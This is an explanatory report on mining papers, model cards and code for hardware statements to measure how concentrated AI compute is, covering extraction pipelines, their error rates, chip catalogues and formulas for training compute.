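# Mining publications for hardware details to monitor the concentration of AI compute

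## Why governments want to know who holds AI compute, and what publications can tell them

Compute, short for computing power, is one of the main inputs to artificial intelligence, alongside data, algorithms and skilled people. Most of it comes from specialised processors that a handful of companies design and even fewer manufacture. Governments subsidise these processors, restrict their export and increasingly want to know who has them. Some of the evidence is public. Researchers and developers often state which processors they used when they publish papers, code or model cards (the fact sheets released with a model). Software can now collect such statements from thousands of documents at a time, a technique known as literature mining.

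### AI chips and training compute

An AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models. During training, a model learns from data. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), which developed from chips for drawing computer graphics. Others include Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend.

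The unit for counting computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of FLOP per second, and describes how fast a chip works. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, estimated it with a simple product:

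number of chips × speed of each chip × running time

The GTX 1080 Ti, an older Nvidia graphics card, has a peak speed of about 10.6 trillion FLOP/s, so eight of them running for ten days could perform at most 7.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The actual total would be lower, because no training run keeps its chips at peak speed throughout. The number of chips, their speed and the running time all affect the total, but they have not grown equally. AlexNet, the image-recognition model that made GPUs popular in AI research, trained on two GPUs for five to six days in 2012. NoisyStudent, a 2019 model for the same task, trained on about 1,000 TPUs for six days. The running time hardly changed, so a reader who knew only the chip type and the number of days would miss a 500-fold difference in the number of chips.

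Chips also calculate faster when the numbers are less precise. Halving the precision roughly doubles the speed, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes statistics on AI. Chips therefore need to be compared at the same precision. Epoch AI measures fleets in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, that would match a fleet's peak speed. *AI Chip Owners*, also by Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision by that of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit reflects only peak speed, so two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents may perform quite differently on a particular job.

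### Owning chips, renting them and using them

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, often own few of the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and 1.19 million for Anthropic at the end of 2025. Epoch AI counts the rented chips towards the cloud companies' totals in its separate data on ownership.

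Google DeepMind poses the opposite problem. Google owns a very large number of AI chips, but it also rents some to outside customers and uses some for search and advertising, so outsiders have to guess how much computing power DeepMind gets. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's compute at 1.58 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of about 1.0 to 2.5 million.

A single training run uses only part of a lab's compute. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about equally between inference and research and development. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024, experiments used most of OpenAI's research and development compute and final training runs used the rest. If that pattern held in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute that year. A hardware statement (a passage in which authors say what chips they used for their own work) usually describes a run or a set of experiments,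 so even a complete and accurate one leaves out the lab's other chips.

### Why governments watch compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the fullest case for watching compute. It contrasts chips with AI's other inputs, data and algorithms, which anyone with a copy can easily pass on and the original owner cannot take back. A chip is a physical object with a finite speed. While one company is using it, nobody else can, and whoever holds it can shut others out. Chips can also be counted, and their specifications are easy to measure. Large numbers of them need big buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide.

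Cost makes large holdings even rarer. Nvidia's flagship chip sold for $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, although the later chip performs about seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Frontier projects need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Epoch AI found that chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists.

TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designs them, and makes most of them in Taiwan. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML supplies, and on fast memory from three suppliers. A government that can influence one of these firms can influence the supply of chips to a whole country, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China on this basis since October 2022. Several governments also attach legal duties to models whose training compute exceeds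 a set threshold.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the idea has limits. Some narrow models could be dangerous with little compute, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount that a given capability requires. Monitoring also carries risks, since a regulator with full knowledge of who is computing what would hold commercially sensitive information that spies and competitors would want. These objections count against using compute as the only measure of risk, but they are weaker against the more modest aim of finding out how unequally it is spread.

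### What concentration means

Compute concentration is how unequally computing power is spread over organisations, countries or chip makers, and its level depends on which of these is measured. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Among chip designers, Nvidia accounted for over 66% of computing capacity. By country, 72% of the AI compute sold or made since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to a summary of customs-based estimates in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Compute is less concentrated among users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the five best-resourced AI developers probably had access to less than half of global compute at the end of 2025, and that much of the rest goes to cloud customers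 and to uses such as recommending posts and advertisements.

Concentrated ownership is a form of power because the owner of a chip decides who can use it and for what. It can also affect competition. Google supplies much of Anthropic's compute, but Google DeepMind competes with Anthropic, so Google could in principle favour its own lab. Competition authorities in Britain and the United States were looking into cloud services by 2023.

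Publications show most directly how the concentration of compute affects research. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, used the term "compute divide" for the gap between organisations that can afford modern AI research and those that cannot. They argued that large technology firms and elite universities were pushing other universities out of the leading conferences. If only a few organisations can run large experiments, they also choose which questions get studied, and outsiders have trouble checking their results.

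### Three things a monitor wants to know

A body that monitors compute has to find out which organisation trained each model, which chips it used, and what share of all compute each organisation holds. Publications are a good source for only some of this information.

It is usually easiest to establish who trained a model, because papers list their authors' names and affiliations, but joint work complicates this. Ahmed and Wahed estimated that the rise of deep learning added about 41 papers per AI conference per year with authors from both firms and universities, compared with about 8 from firms alone. When a company and a university publish together, the author list does not show whose chips were used, or whether both rented them from someone else.

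Publications reveal chips only when authors choose to name them, as many academic authors do. Frontier labs have the most compute, but according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), they rarely disclose exactly which chips they have available. Publications therefore give the least detail about the labs a monitor would most want to know about.

Publications are least able to show an organisation's share of all compute. To calculate it, a monitor needs the size of the organisation's whole fleet of chips and the size of the world's, and no collection of papers contains either. Epoch AI builds its totals from chip makers' revenue, analysts' estimates and press reports, and models the labs' use from electrical power and spending. Mining papers can supply reported capacity, which is the number of chips reported in the papers multiplied by the chips' peak speed. This measure does not include how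 long the chips ran. A monitor can calculate how unequally reported capacity is spread over a set of papers, but needs other evidence to infer how the world's chips are spread. Sastry and colleagues came to a similar view of public information in general, writing that it usually gives a rough sense of which actors have a lot of compute but is too coarse on its own for a high degree of visibility.

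### Literature mining before language models

Literature mining is the use of software to find facts in large collections of documents and combine them. Biologists developed much of the practice, beginning in 1999 with work on genes and on interactions between proteins, according to *A Review of Recent Advancement in Integrating Omics Data with Literature Mining*. The field distinguishes between retrieval, which returns the papers that match a query, and extraction, which returns the facts inside them, as *Textpresso*, a paper on a search tool for biologists, explains. For AI hardware, retrieval means gathering the right papers, and extraction means turning a phrase like "eight A100 GPUs" into a chip model and a number. Measuring concentration then requires adding up those records by organisation or by year.

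Early researchers had to choose between covering many papers and reading them closely. Ahmed and Wahed chose breadth, covering 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. They treated the 2012 ImageNet contest, which AlexNet won, as an unexpected shock that made GPUs important for AI but had little effect on other fields of computer science. They used 47 conferences outside AI to estimate what would have happened at ten AI conferences without the shock. Compared with that estimate, 46 large technology firms together published about 44 more papers per AI conference per year, and the top 50 universities about 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published about 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 about 6 fewer.

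These results are about authorship, and Ahmed and Wahed did not count any organisation's chips. To connect the results to compute, they compared how often certain terms appeared in abstracts, and found that large firms and top universities mentioned GPUs more than lower-ranked universities did. They also used an annual OpenAI estimate of the computation behind the best-known models, but it gives one value per year for the whole field, so it cannot distinguish between organisations. The firms had other advantages as well, including private data and the money to hire professors, and the study cannot cleanly separate these from compute. Its finding that participation became more unequal is well supported. Unequal access to compute is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect.

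Thompson and colleagues reviewed 1,058 papers by hand, looking for the computation each model needed and the type, number and running time of its chips. When authors named a chip but not its speed, the researchers looked the speed up in manufacturers' specifications or public databases, much as later studies would do. The results by benchmark (a standard test on which researchers compare models) show that the papers contained little of this information.

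| Task and benchmark | Models | With computation per pass | With enough hardware detail | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, ImageNet | 166 | 62 | 43 | 35 |
| Image classification, CIFAR-10 | 91 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classification, CIFAR-100 | 66 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Object detection, MS COCO | 95 | 27 | 33 | 11 |
| Named-entity recognition, CoNLL 2003 | 40 | 5 | 13 | 3 |
| Translation, English to French | 33 | 9 | 13 | 4 |
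| Translation, English to German | 42 | 4 | 13 | 2 |
| Question answering, SQuAD 1.1 | 60 | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| Speech recognition, Switchboard | 16 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Only 9 of the 33 English-French translation models came with a computation figure. That figure is the number of operations in a single pass through the network, not training compute, which covers a great many passes. The column on hardware detail is more useful for monitoring because it counts the models for which the number of chips, their speed and the training time could be multiplied together. This was possible for 13 of the 33 English-French models, and for 137 of the 609 entries (22%) across all nine benchmarks.

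Both studies are dated. Their data end around the time the largest language models began to appear, and authors have since become more willing to name their chips, at least in language research. But the gaps Thompson and colleagues found were due to information missing from the papers themselves, so a faster reader would have found the same gaps.

Epoch AI took the manual approach furthest. Its researchers built a database by hand from papers and other public sources, and Epoch AI now lists the training compute, size and cost of more than 3,700 models and the specifications of over 180 AI chips. The chip list has been useful outside Epoch AI too, since anyone who extracts a chip's name from a paper also needs its speed.

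In 2025 and 2026 researchers began using language models to read the papers. These models can search full texts for the details that Thompson and colleagues wanted, at a scale closer to that of Ahmed and Wahed. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to 5,889 conference papers, and *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) applied the Chinese model DeepSeek-v3.2 to 13,921.

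## Finding hardware statements in papers, model cards and code

The study by Chen and colleagues documents its method most fully of the extraction studies from 2025 and 2026. It covers papers from 2020 to 2025 in the main programmes of ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, three leading conferences on natural language processing (NLP, the part of AI that deals with text). The team published its instructions to the language model, the rules for its human annotators and its error rates alongside the results. A reader can therefore follow a hardware statement from the PDF to a database record and see where it might get lost.

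### From PDF to record

A PDF stores text as characters at fixed positions on a page, often in two columns, so software first has to put the words back in reading order. Chen and colleagues used the program MinerU for this. They then removed each paper's introduction and related-work section, because authors describe other people's research there, which might lead the language model to attribute someone else's chips to the paper. The pipeline therefore misses any hardware statement that appears only in an introduction, but the loss is probably small because authors usually describe their equipment in the experiments section or an appendix.

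Next, the team cut the remaining text into windows of 3,000 characters, or roughly 500 words. Each window repeats the last 300 characters of the one before, so any phrase of up to 300 characters appears whole in at least one window. A paper with 60,000 characters yields 23 windows. The team preferred short windows to whole papers because they contain less distracting material, such as irrelevant appendix tables, and make requests to the model cheaper and more stable. Even so, the full set came to about 274 million input tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or nearly 20,000 per paper. Short windows also remove context. If authors name their chips in one paragraph and say how many they used several paragraphs later, the two facts may end up in different windows, and the record will then lack the number of chips.

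The team then prompted the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 to extract from each window only the hardware that the authors used in their own experiments. The model had to answer in JSON, a plain-text format with labelled fields. Each record has one field for the chip's name and one for the number of chips. GPUs, TPUs and similar processors count, but ordinary processors (CPUs), memory, running time, cloud services, software and the names of AI models do not. If a window contains no qualifying hardware, the correct answer is an empty list.

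The language model may enter a number only if the text states it, or 1 if the text clearly refers to a single device. Otherwise it must leave the field empty. The human annotators followed the same rule and could not deduce a number from the size of the trained model or the usual configuration of a cloud server. Without this rule, a language model might well enter eight, the number of GPUs in a typical AI server, and nobody could later tell that guess from a number stated in the text.

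The prompt also contains solved examples. In one of them, a paper describes training one model on 4 V100s (an Nvidia chip from 2017) and another on 16. The correct answer is two records, not one of 20 chips, because the same chips may have been used for both models.

Finally, the team merged duplicate records from the same paper and kept the passage each record came from, so that a person can check the record against the source. The records don't include running times, so readers can't use them to calculate chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran).

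### Other people's chips, and chips without a number

Authors often mention hardware that someone else used. In another example from the prompt, the authors contrast an earlier team's 64 V100s with their own eight A100s, a newer Nvidia chip. A search for chip names would find both, but only the eight A100s should be recorded. When authors retrain or test a baseline, an existing model they compare with their own, the chips they use for it also count, but the chips another team used to train it do not.

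A mistake of this kind can do a lot of damage because, when a paper describes several configurations, Chen and colleagues use only the largest one in their later calculations. Suppose authors who used eight chips mention another team that used 1,024 of the same type. If the language model attributes the 1,024 chips to the authors, the false record replaces the correct one, and the paper's chip count is 128 times too high. Missing a statement is less harmful because it usually just removes one paper from the data.

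The other difficult case is a sentence such as "experiments ran on A100 GPUs", which names a chip but gives no number. The record then has the chip's name and an empty field for the number. For some analyses the team counts such a paper as having one chip, and for the rest it leaves the paper out. One chip is a lower bound, since the plural implies at least two and the true number could be in the hundreds. Of the 6,900 papers in which the team could identify a chip model, 1,540 gave no number. Vaguer phrases such as "GPU servers" are no use, because nobody can look up the speed of an unnamed chip.

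### Accuracy on 400 papers

To measure errors, the researchers needed correct answers for comparison. One of them labelled 400 papers by hand, and a second doctoral student independently labelled 120 of the same papers. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

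A kappa of 0 means that two people agree no more often than chance, and 1 means that they always agree. The easiest question was whether there was valid evidence of the authors' own hardware, and the two annotators' kappa on it was 0.94. They gave exactly the same chip model for 109 of the 120 papers (91%) and the same number of chips for 105 (87.5%). They resolved the differences by going back to the text. Only one person judged each of the other 280 papers.

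The team then ran four language models on the task, five times each. Precision is the share of a model's records that are correct, and recall is the share of the true records that it finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

| Model | Name: precision | Name: recall | Name: F1 | Name and number: precision | Name and number: recall | Name and number: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
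| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.918 | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.865 | 0.894 | 0.879 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.924 | 0.940 | 0.932 | 0.876 | 0.890 | 0.882 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.927 | 0.933 | 0.930 | 0.842 | 0.848 | 0.845 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.907 | 0.842 | 0.874 | 0.864 | 0.802 | 0.832 |

About 86–87% of the records from DeepSeek-V3.2 had both the right chip and the right number, and the model found about 89% of the true records. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.003 higher on the combined task, which is no more than the usual variation between runs of the same model. The researchers chose DeepSeek-V3.2 because of the cost of processing the full set.

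GPT-4o mini, the oldest of the four, made few false claims but missed a fifth of the true records. GPT-5.4 mini found names nearly as well as the leading models but was clearly worse at matching them to the right numbers. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had scores on numbers close to the rate at which the two human annotators agreed. The measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but the better models seem to perform about as well on these papers as a second trained reader would.

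### Whether the scores carry over to other papers

Chen and colleagues chose most of their 400 test papers using a checklist that EMNLP 2025 required authors to fill in. Item C1 covers model size, computing budget and infrastructure, and the researchers selected papers whose authors had answered that they reported these details. The answers often point to the relevant section, which the researchers used to find passages for labelling. This saved a great deal of reading, but it meant that most of the test set consisted of recent papers by authors who had just answered a question about their hardware.

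Hardware statements may well be harder to find in older papers. In the full collection, the share of papers with an identifiable chip model rose from about 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2025. If the pipeline misses more statements in older papers, the true rise is smaller. The test set contains too few older papers to check this.

Precision is also likely to fall in the full collection. About half of the 13,921 papers contain no chip model that the team could identify, and in many of these the only hardware mentioned will be other people's. If 100 papers each contain one true statement, and a model finds 90 of them and adds 10 false records, its precision is 90%. If it then extracts another 10 false records from 100 papers with no true statements, its precision over all 200 papers is 82%, although the model has not changed.

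The test may also not have counted a statement as missed if the pipeline lost it during PDF conversion or when deleting the introduction. All four models received the same candidate passages, so the scores mainly measure how well a model interprets a passage once someone has found it.

NLP papers are also fairly uniform. Chen and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to journals, preprints, industrial technical reports or other machine-learning conferences. A company's technical report, for example, can describe several clusters and training stages.

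Hao and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on a different set of papers, from eight conferences including general machine-learning ones. They ran the extraction ten times and took the majority answer, which removes random errors but not consistent ones. Two researchers then checked 312 papers without seeing the model's answers. According to the study, the researchers found the number of GPUs in 172 papers, and the model found it in 116. Even if all of the model's answers were correct, its recall would be only 67%, compared with 80% for names and numbers in the test by Chen and colleagues.

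The figure of 172 is doubtful, however. Authors had told the team how many GPUs they used for 288 of these papers, and 288 minus 116 is 172. The same subtraction reproduces the figures for chip types and GPU hours. The published figures may therefore count the papers in which the model found nothing, rather than those in which the researchers found something. Until this is resolved, the comparison is weak evidence that accuracy drops outside NLP, and the composition of the test set remains the better reason for doubt. Checking a new random sample of a few hundred papers across years and conferences would take modest work and answer most of these questions.

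### Counting chip names

A much simpler technique is to search a collection of papers for the names of chips and count the results. Zeta Alpha, a company with a searchable index of AI papers, has done this since 2022 for the *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field. In an early description of the method in the report, the company said it had excluded GitHub documentation and Hugging Face resources and had extrapolated its 2022 total from the results on 4 December.

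The result depends on which hardware names are on the search list. Air Street Press' *91% of AI papers used NVIDIA in 2024* lists ten for Nvidia, from the old K80 to the H100, together with the Jetson boards used in robots. It omits the RTX A6000, a workstation card that Chen and colleagues found more and more often in later years, so a paper that names only this card would be missing from the Nvidia count. The list also includes "Titan", a word with other meanings that could produce false matches.

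The larger problem is that a paper can mention a chip its authors didn't use. That headline refers to papers that "used" Nvidia chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Compute Index v4 (June 2025)* (2025) variously describes what it counts as papers that mention the use of a chip, papers that cite it and just "mentions". The notes to State of AI Report's *Compute Index*, the live version, define the figure as papers that "cite the use of" specific chips. None of these descriptions includes a step that separates the authors' own hardware from other people's. The 2025 edition used GPT-4o mini only to sort 6,356 papers by topic. Under this method, a paper whose authors used eight A100s and mentioned someone else's TPUs could count for both Nvidia and Google.

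Counting names also does not show how many chips anyone used. A paper from a student with one A100 counts the same as a paper from a company with 2,000. Figures for the current year are partly forecasts. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted papers up to 1 June and projected the rest of the year, and its analysts have since updated the live charts with counts up to 1 September. They warn that the largest developers publish less of their best work, and that authors who use a model through a company's online service often do not know or state which chips it runs on.

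The technique takes little enough work to cover nearly 49,000 papers for 2024 alone, more than three times the whole collection of Chen and colleagues, and anyone with access to the index can repeat the search. If the share of false matches stays about the same from year to year, it hardly affects the trend for a common chip, but a few dozen false matches can considerably change the totals for a rare one. Zeta Alpha also noted that most papers naming startups' chips have authors from those startups, so these counts are weak evidence of use by outside customers.

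### Searching model cards and code for software traces

Many developers release a model without a research paper, or with one that does not mention hardware. The model card or code may still contain evidence of the hardware they used. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) looked for such evidence among the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing AI models. The team, from Hugging Face and the Centre for European Policy Studies, wanted to know which company's chips the developers had used for training.

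Their program examines up to three sources for each model: the model card, the linked research paper and the GitHub code repository. A separate classifier searches each source for terms associated with a chip maker, which the team rated as strong or medium evidence. A strong term can end the search immediately. If the program finds only medium terms, it passes the case to a language model, which must give a definite answer.

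| Chip maker | Examples of strong terms | Examples of medium terms |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | cuda, nvidia-smi, names of certain Amazon rental servers | A100, H100, V100, RTX |
| AMD | rocm, hipify, rccl | MI250, MI300X |
| Google | TPU, libtpu, cloud-tpu | TPU v2 to v5 |
| Amazon | trainium, inferentia, neuron-sdk | trn1, inf1 |
| Huawei | ascend, mindspore, hccl, 昇腾 | Ascend 910A to 910D, Atlas 800 |

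The program covers seven Western and seven Chinese chip makers and includes Chinese-language names, which an English search would miss. It leaves out Cerebras and SambaNova, although Ríos and colleagues know of models trained on both companies' chips. It is also narrower than the pipeline of Chen and colleagues, because it identifies the maker of the chips but not the number used.

Several of the strong terms relate more to running a model than to training it. Inferentia is Amazon's chip for inference, and Core ML, one of the terms for Apple, is software for running models on Apple devices. Adding a Core ML version so that people can use a model on their phones reveals nothing about how the model was trained. The methods appendix gives no accuracy score, so the size of the resulting error is unknown. However, anyone could check a sample of the labels by hand, because the team has published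 its code and data.

### Why CUDA is weak proof of Nvidia chips

CUDA is Nvidia's software platform for running calculations on its GPUs. The word "cuda" is very common in AI code, but the same code can run on other companies' hardware. The word is therefore much weaker evidence that a developer trained a model on Nvidia chips than Ríos and colleagues suggest in ranking it as strong.

Most of these references to CUDA come from PyTorch, a widely used programming library for AI. In PyTorch, a programmer selects the GPU by naming the device "cuda". PyTorch's *HIP (ROCm) semantics* (2021) explains that the developers kept the same commands when they added support for AMD chips, so that existing programs would need few or no changes. A line that selects "cuda" therefore also works on an AMD chip, and a reader cannot tell from the code alone whether the developer had an Nvidia or an AMD chip.

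A developer could train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips and still publish a script full of references to CUDA. According to Huawei's *Automatic Migration*, a user adds three import lines at the top of a training script written for GPUs and then runs it on Ascend, with manual changes only for the few commands that Ascend does not support. A test for torch_npu, the software that connects PyTorch to Ascend chips, requests a block of data on "cuda" and then checks that it is on an NPU, the general name for processors like Huawei's. In that test, an environment variable (a setting outside the main program) turns on the replacement of "cuda" with the NPU.

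The code in a repository may also be unrelated to the original training. Developers often publish it so that other people can run or adapt a model, and most of those people have Nvidia chips. DiffSynth-Studio's *GPU/NPU Support*, a guide for users of a toolkit for running and training models, is typical. Its sample code works on Nvidia GPUs by default, and most models run on AMD chips without changes. For Ascend, the guide tells users to replace "cuda" with "npu". These instructions are about the users' computers and don't show which chips the models were trained on. Huawei's terms have the same problem, since a repository may mention Ascend only because its developers want Chinese users to be able to run the model.

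Nvidia chips are so common that a guess of "Nvidia" will usually be right, whether or not the code mentions CUDA. Most mistakes will involve developers who trained on AMD or Huawei chips, the cases from which a monitor would learn something new. The program can stop searching when it finds "cuda", so it may miss a sentence in the paper that names an Ascend chip. The ranking of the terms is also hard to defend, because "A100" ranks only as medium, yet a statement that a model was trained on A100s is better evidence than a device name in a script. The program found Nvidia terms for 1,581 of 3,876 models, and it would be useful to count how many of those labels rest on CUDA alone.

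### Labelling number formats

Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) used a similar mix of papers and code to find which number format (for example 16-bit or 32-bit) developers had used in training, since a chip's speed depends on it. The researchers started with 837 well-known models and collected their technical reports and GitHub repositories. A script searched these for keywords such as "fp16" and "mixed_precision", kept 3,000 characters on either side of each match and merged overlapping passages.

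The language model GPT-4.1 then extracted findings from each source, along with the supporting text. It compared the findings across sources and chose one label for the model being studied, or reported that there was no information. Where sources conflicted, the researchers told it to trust technical reports over repositories, because developers often update their code after a release. They allowed it to make inferences from software traces, but required it to distinguish these from direct statements. This is a more careful use of code than choosing a label from a single term.

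The method produced a label for 272 of the 837 models, about a third. The researchers compared its output with 194 entries they had labelled by hand and found 8 errors, or 4%. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, gives the same error rate for 192 models. This looks much better than the scores for hardware, but the task is easier, because each model needs only one label from a short list, while a hardware record needs both the right chip and the right number. Most of the errors occurred where GPT-4.1 had to infer the format from indirect clues, such as the chips available at the time or a library's default settings. It sometimes drew confident conclusions from weak evidence, the kind of mistake that Chen and colleagues tried to prevent by forbidding inference.

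## Turning a hardware statement into an amount of compute

An extracted record such as "A100, 8" gives the chip's name and the number of chips but not their speed. Researchers find the speed by matching the name to a catalogue of chips, then multiply it by the number of chips to get the total capacity of the reported hardware. To estimate training compute, they also need to know how long the chips ran and what share of their peak speed they achieved, but few papers give either.

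### Matching a name to a chip

Chen and colleagues took their chip specifications from manufacturers' documents and Epoch AI's *Data on Machine Learning Hardware* (2024), a free catalogue of AI chips. A separate program with fixed rules, rather than the language model that extracted the chip names, matched them to the catalogue. It standardised capitalisation and memory sizes and removed uninformative words such as "GPU" and "accelerator". It then looked for an identical name in the catalogue or, if there was none, a known alias that belonged to only one chip. The researchers manually added any real chips they found that were missing from the catalogue.

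"A100" on its own is ambiguous, because Nvidia has sold the chip with 40 GB and with 80 GB of memory. If the paper states the memory size, the program uses it. If not, the program picks a default version and marks the version as assumed in the record. For A100s, the choice doesn't affect speed, since both versions peak at 312 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s) in 16-bit calculations.

An H100's peak performance depends on the type of board. Nvidia sells it as a PCIe card for ordinary servers, with a peak of about 756 TFLOP/s, and as an SXM module for dedicated AI servers, with a peak of 989 TFLOP/s. Epoch AI lists the two separately. The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that their program treats a plain "H100" as the PCIe card. "H100 PCIe" is one of the labels that become more common in their later years, and the 95th percentile of capacity in their data is 6,048 TFLOP/s, exactly eight times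 756. Servers with eight H100s usually contain SXM modules, so the capacity recorded for these papers is probably about a quarter too low. Epoch AI's older guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, recommends assuming the SXM version when a paper doesn't specify one, because it assumes that the model was trained on a server cluster.

Some names are too vague to match. The program leaves "GPU", "TPU", "NVIDIA GPU" and "80GB GPU" unresolved. The last could be an A100 or an H100, which is three times as fast. The older guide instead fills such gaps with the average peak speed of the chips in that year's papers. Its 16-bit average for 2020 is 420 TFLOP/s, more than an A100 can reach, because it comes from a small set of notable models. The most common chip in NLP papers that year was the V100, which peaks at 125 TFLOP/s at most. The average would be more than three times too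 high for a typical academic paper, so leaving the record blank is better.

The program also doesn't convert the names of cloud servers into hardware, although many of them identify the hardware completely. For example, Amazon's p4d.24xlarge is a server with eight A100s. A short table compiled from the cloud companies' documentation would recover both the type and number of chips, if the extraction step had kept the server's name.

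Each record also keeps the catalogue entry and the reason for the match. Anyone who disagrees with a default can change it and recalculate the results without extracting the data again.

### Reported capacity

For each paper, Chen and colleagues calculate

reported capacity = the largest value of (number of chips × peak speed of one chip)

where the peak speed is for 16-bit calculations on tensor cores, the parts of a chip that specialise in multiplying matrices. Suppose that a paper describes one experiment on eight V100s and another on four A100s. The V100s come to 8 × 125 = 1,000 TFLOP/s and the A100s to 4 × 312 = 1,248 TFLOP/s, so the paper's reported capacity is 1,248 TFLOP/s. This happens to be the median for 2025, so a typical paper that year had the capacity of four A100s.

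The researchers take the largest configuration instead of the sum because authors often run several experiments on the same machines, and a sum would count those machines more than once. But some configurations are separate, for instance when two institutions each use their own cluster for a joint paper. The largest configuration then leaves out part of the hardware, and it is seldom clear from the paper which case applies.

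Authors may also have used more chips than they reported. Hao and colleagues compared the number of GPUs reported in 140 papers with the number that the first authors gave in a survey. The numbers matched for 54 papers. For 65 papers (46%), the authors had used more GPUs than reported, and for 21 (15%) they had used fewer. Some respondents had left experiments out of the final paper. Others had used several clusters and described only the one they used for most of their experiments. The largest configuration in a paper is therefore often smaller than the largest one its authors used.

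### Training compute from chips and running time

Reported capacity is a speed. Turning it into an amount of computation requires a running time and a utilization rate. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives the formula for developers who need to know whether a model exceeds the compute thresholds that apply under the EU's AI Act:

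training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilization

This is the product Thompson and colleagues used, with utilization as an extra factor. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates the compute for each period and adds up the results.

Utilization is below 100% because chips sometimes wait for data from memory or from each other, and because some calculations are hard to divide evenly among them. Epoch AI gives a typical range of 30–50% for large training runs spread over many chips. Small academic projects may well achieve less. The older Epoch AI guide mentions assuming 10% for projects that make little effort to optimize. Most of the few PhD students consulted for that guide had not actively tried to optimize utilization.

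Epoch AI illustrates the method with ImageGPT, a model for generating images that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI reported that the large version trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the equivalent of one V100 running for 2,500 days. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the estimate is

2,500 × 86,400 s × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Two of these numbers are assumptions. OpenAI did not state the number format, and Epoch AI assumed 16-bit calculations because a large company trained the model in 2020. The utilization of 0.3 is also an assumption.

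Compute can be estimated from chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the running time, even if the developer gives neither figure separately. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) could estimate chip-hours more often than training time. Model cards sometimes state chip-hours directly. The European Commission uses two such cards as examples without naming the models. For an image generator that took 200,000 hours on A100s, it assumes a peak of 300 TFLOP/s and 50% utilization and arrives at about 10²³ FLOP. For a language model that took 370,000 hours on H100s, the result is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A total in chip-hours does not reveal the size of the cluster, because 370,000 hours could mean 500 chips for a month or 5,000 chips for three days.

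### Training compute from parameters and data

Anyone who knows a language model's size and the amount of text it processed can estimate its training compute without any hardware details. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. In a dense transformer, every parameter (an adjustable number that the model learns) takes part in processing every token. The usual approximation for these models is

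training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The 6 comes from adding the operations in two steps. In the forward pass, the model processes the text and makes a prediction. This takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the training software calculates how to adjust the parameters. This takes two calculations for each layer, each about as large as that layer's forward pass, which adds another 4 FLOP.

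The European Commission applies the formula to several more unnamed models. One with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another, with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the larger model. A third was trained on 164 passes through a dataset of 61 billion tokens, or about 10 trillion tokens in total. The formula requires this total, and entering the size of the dataset instead would give a result 164 times too low.

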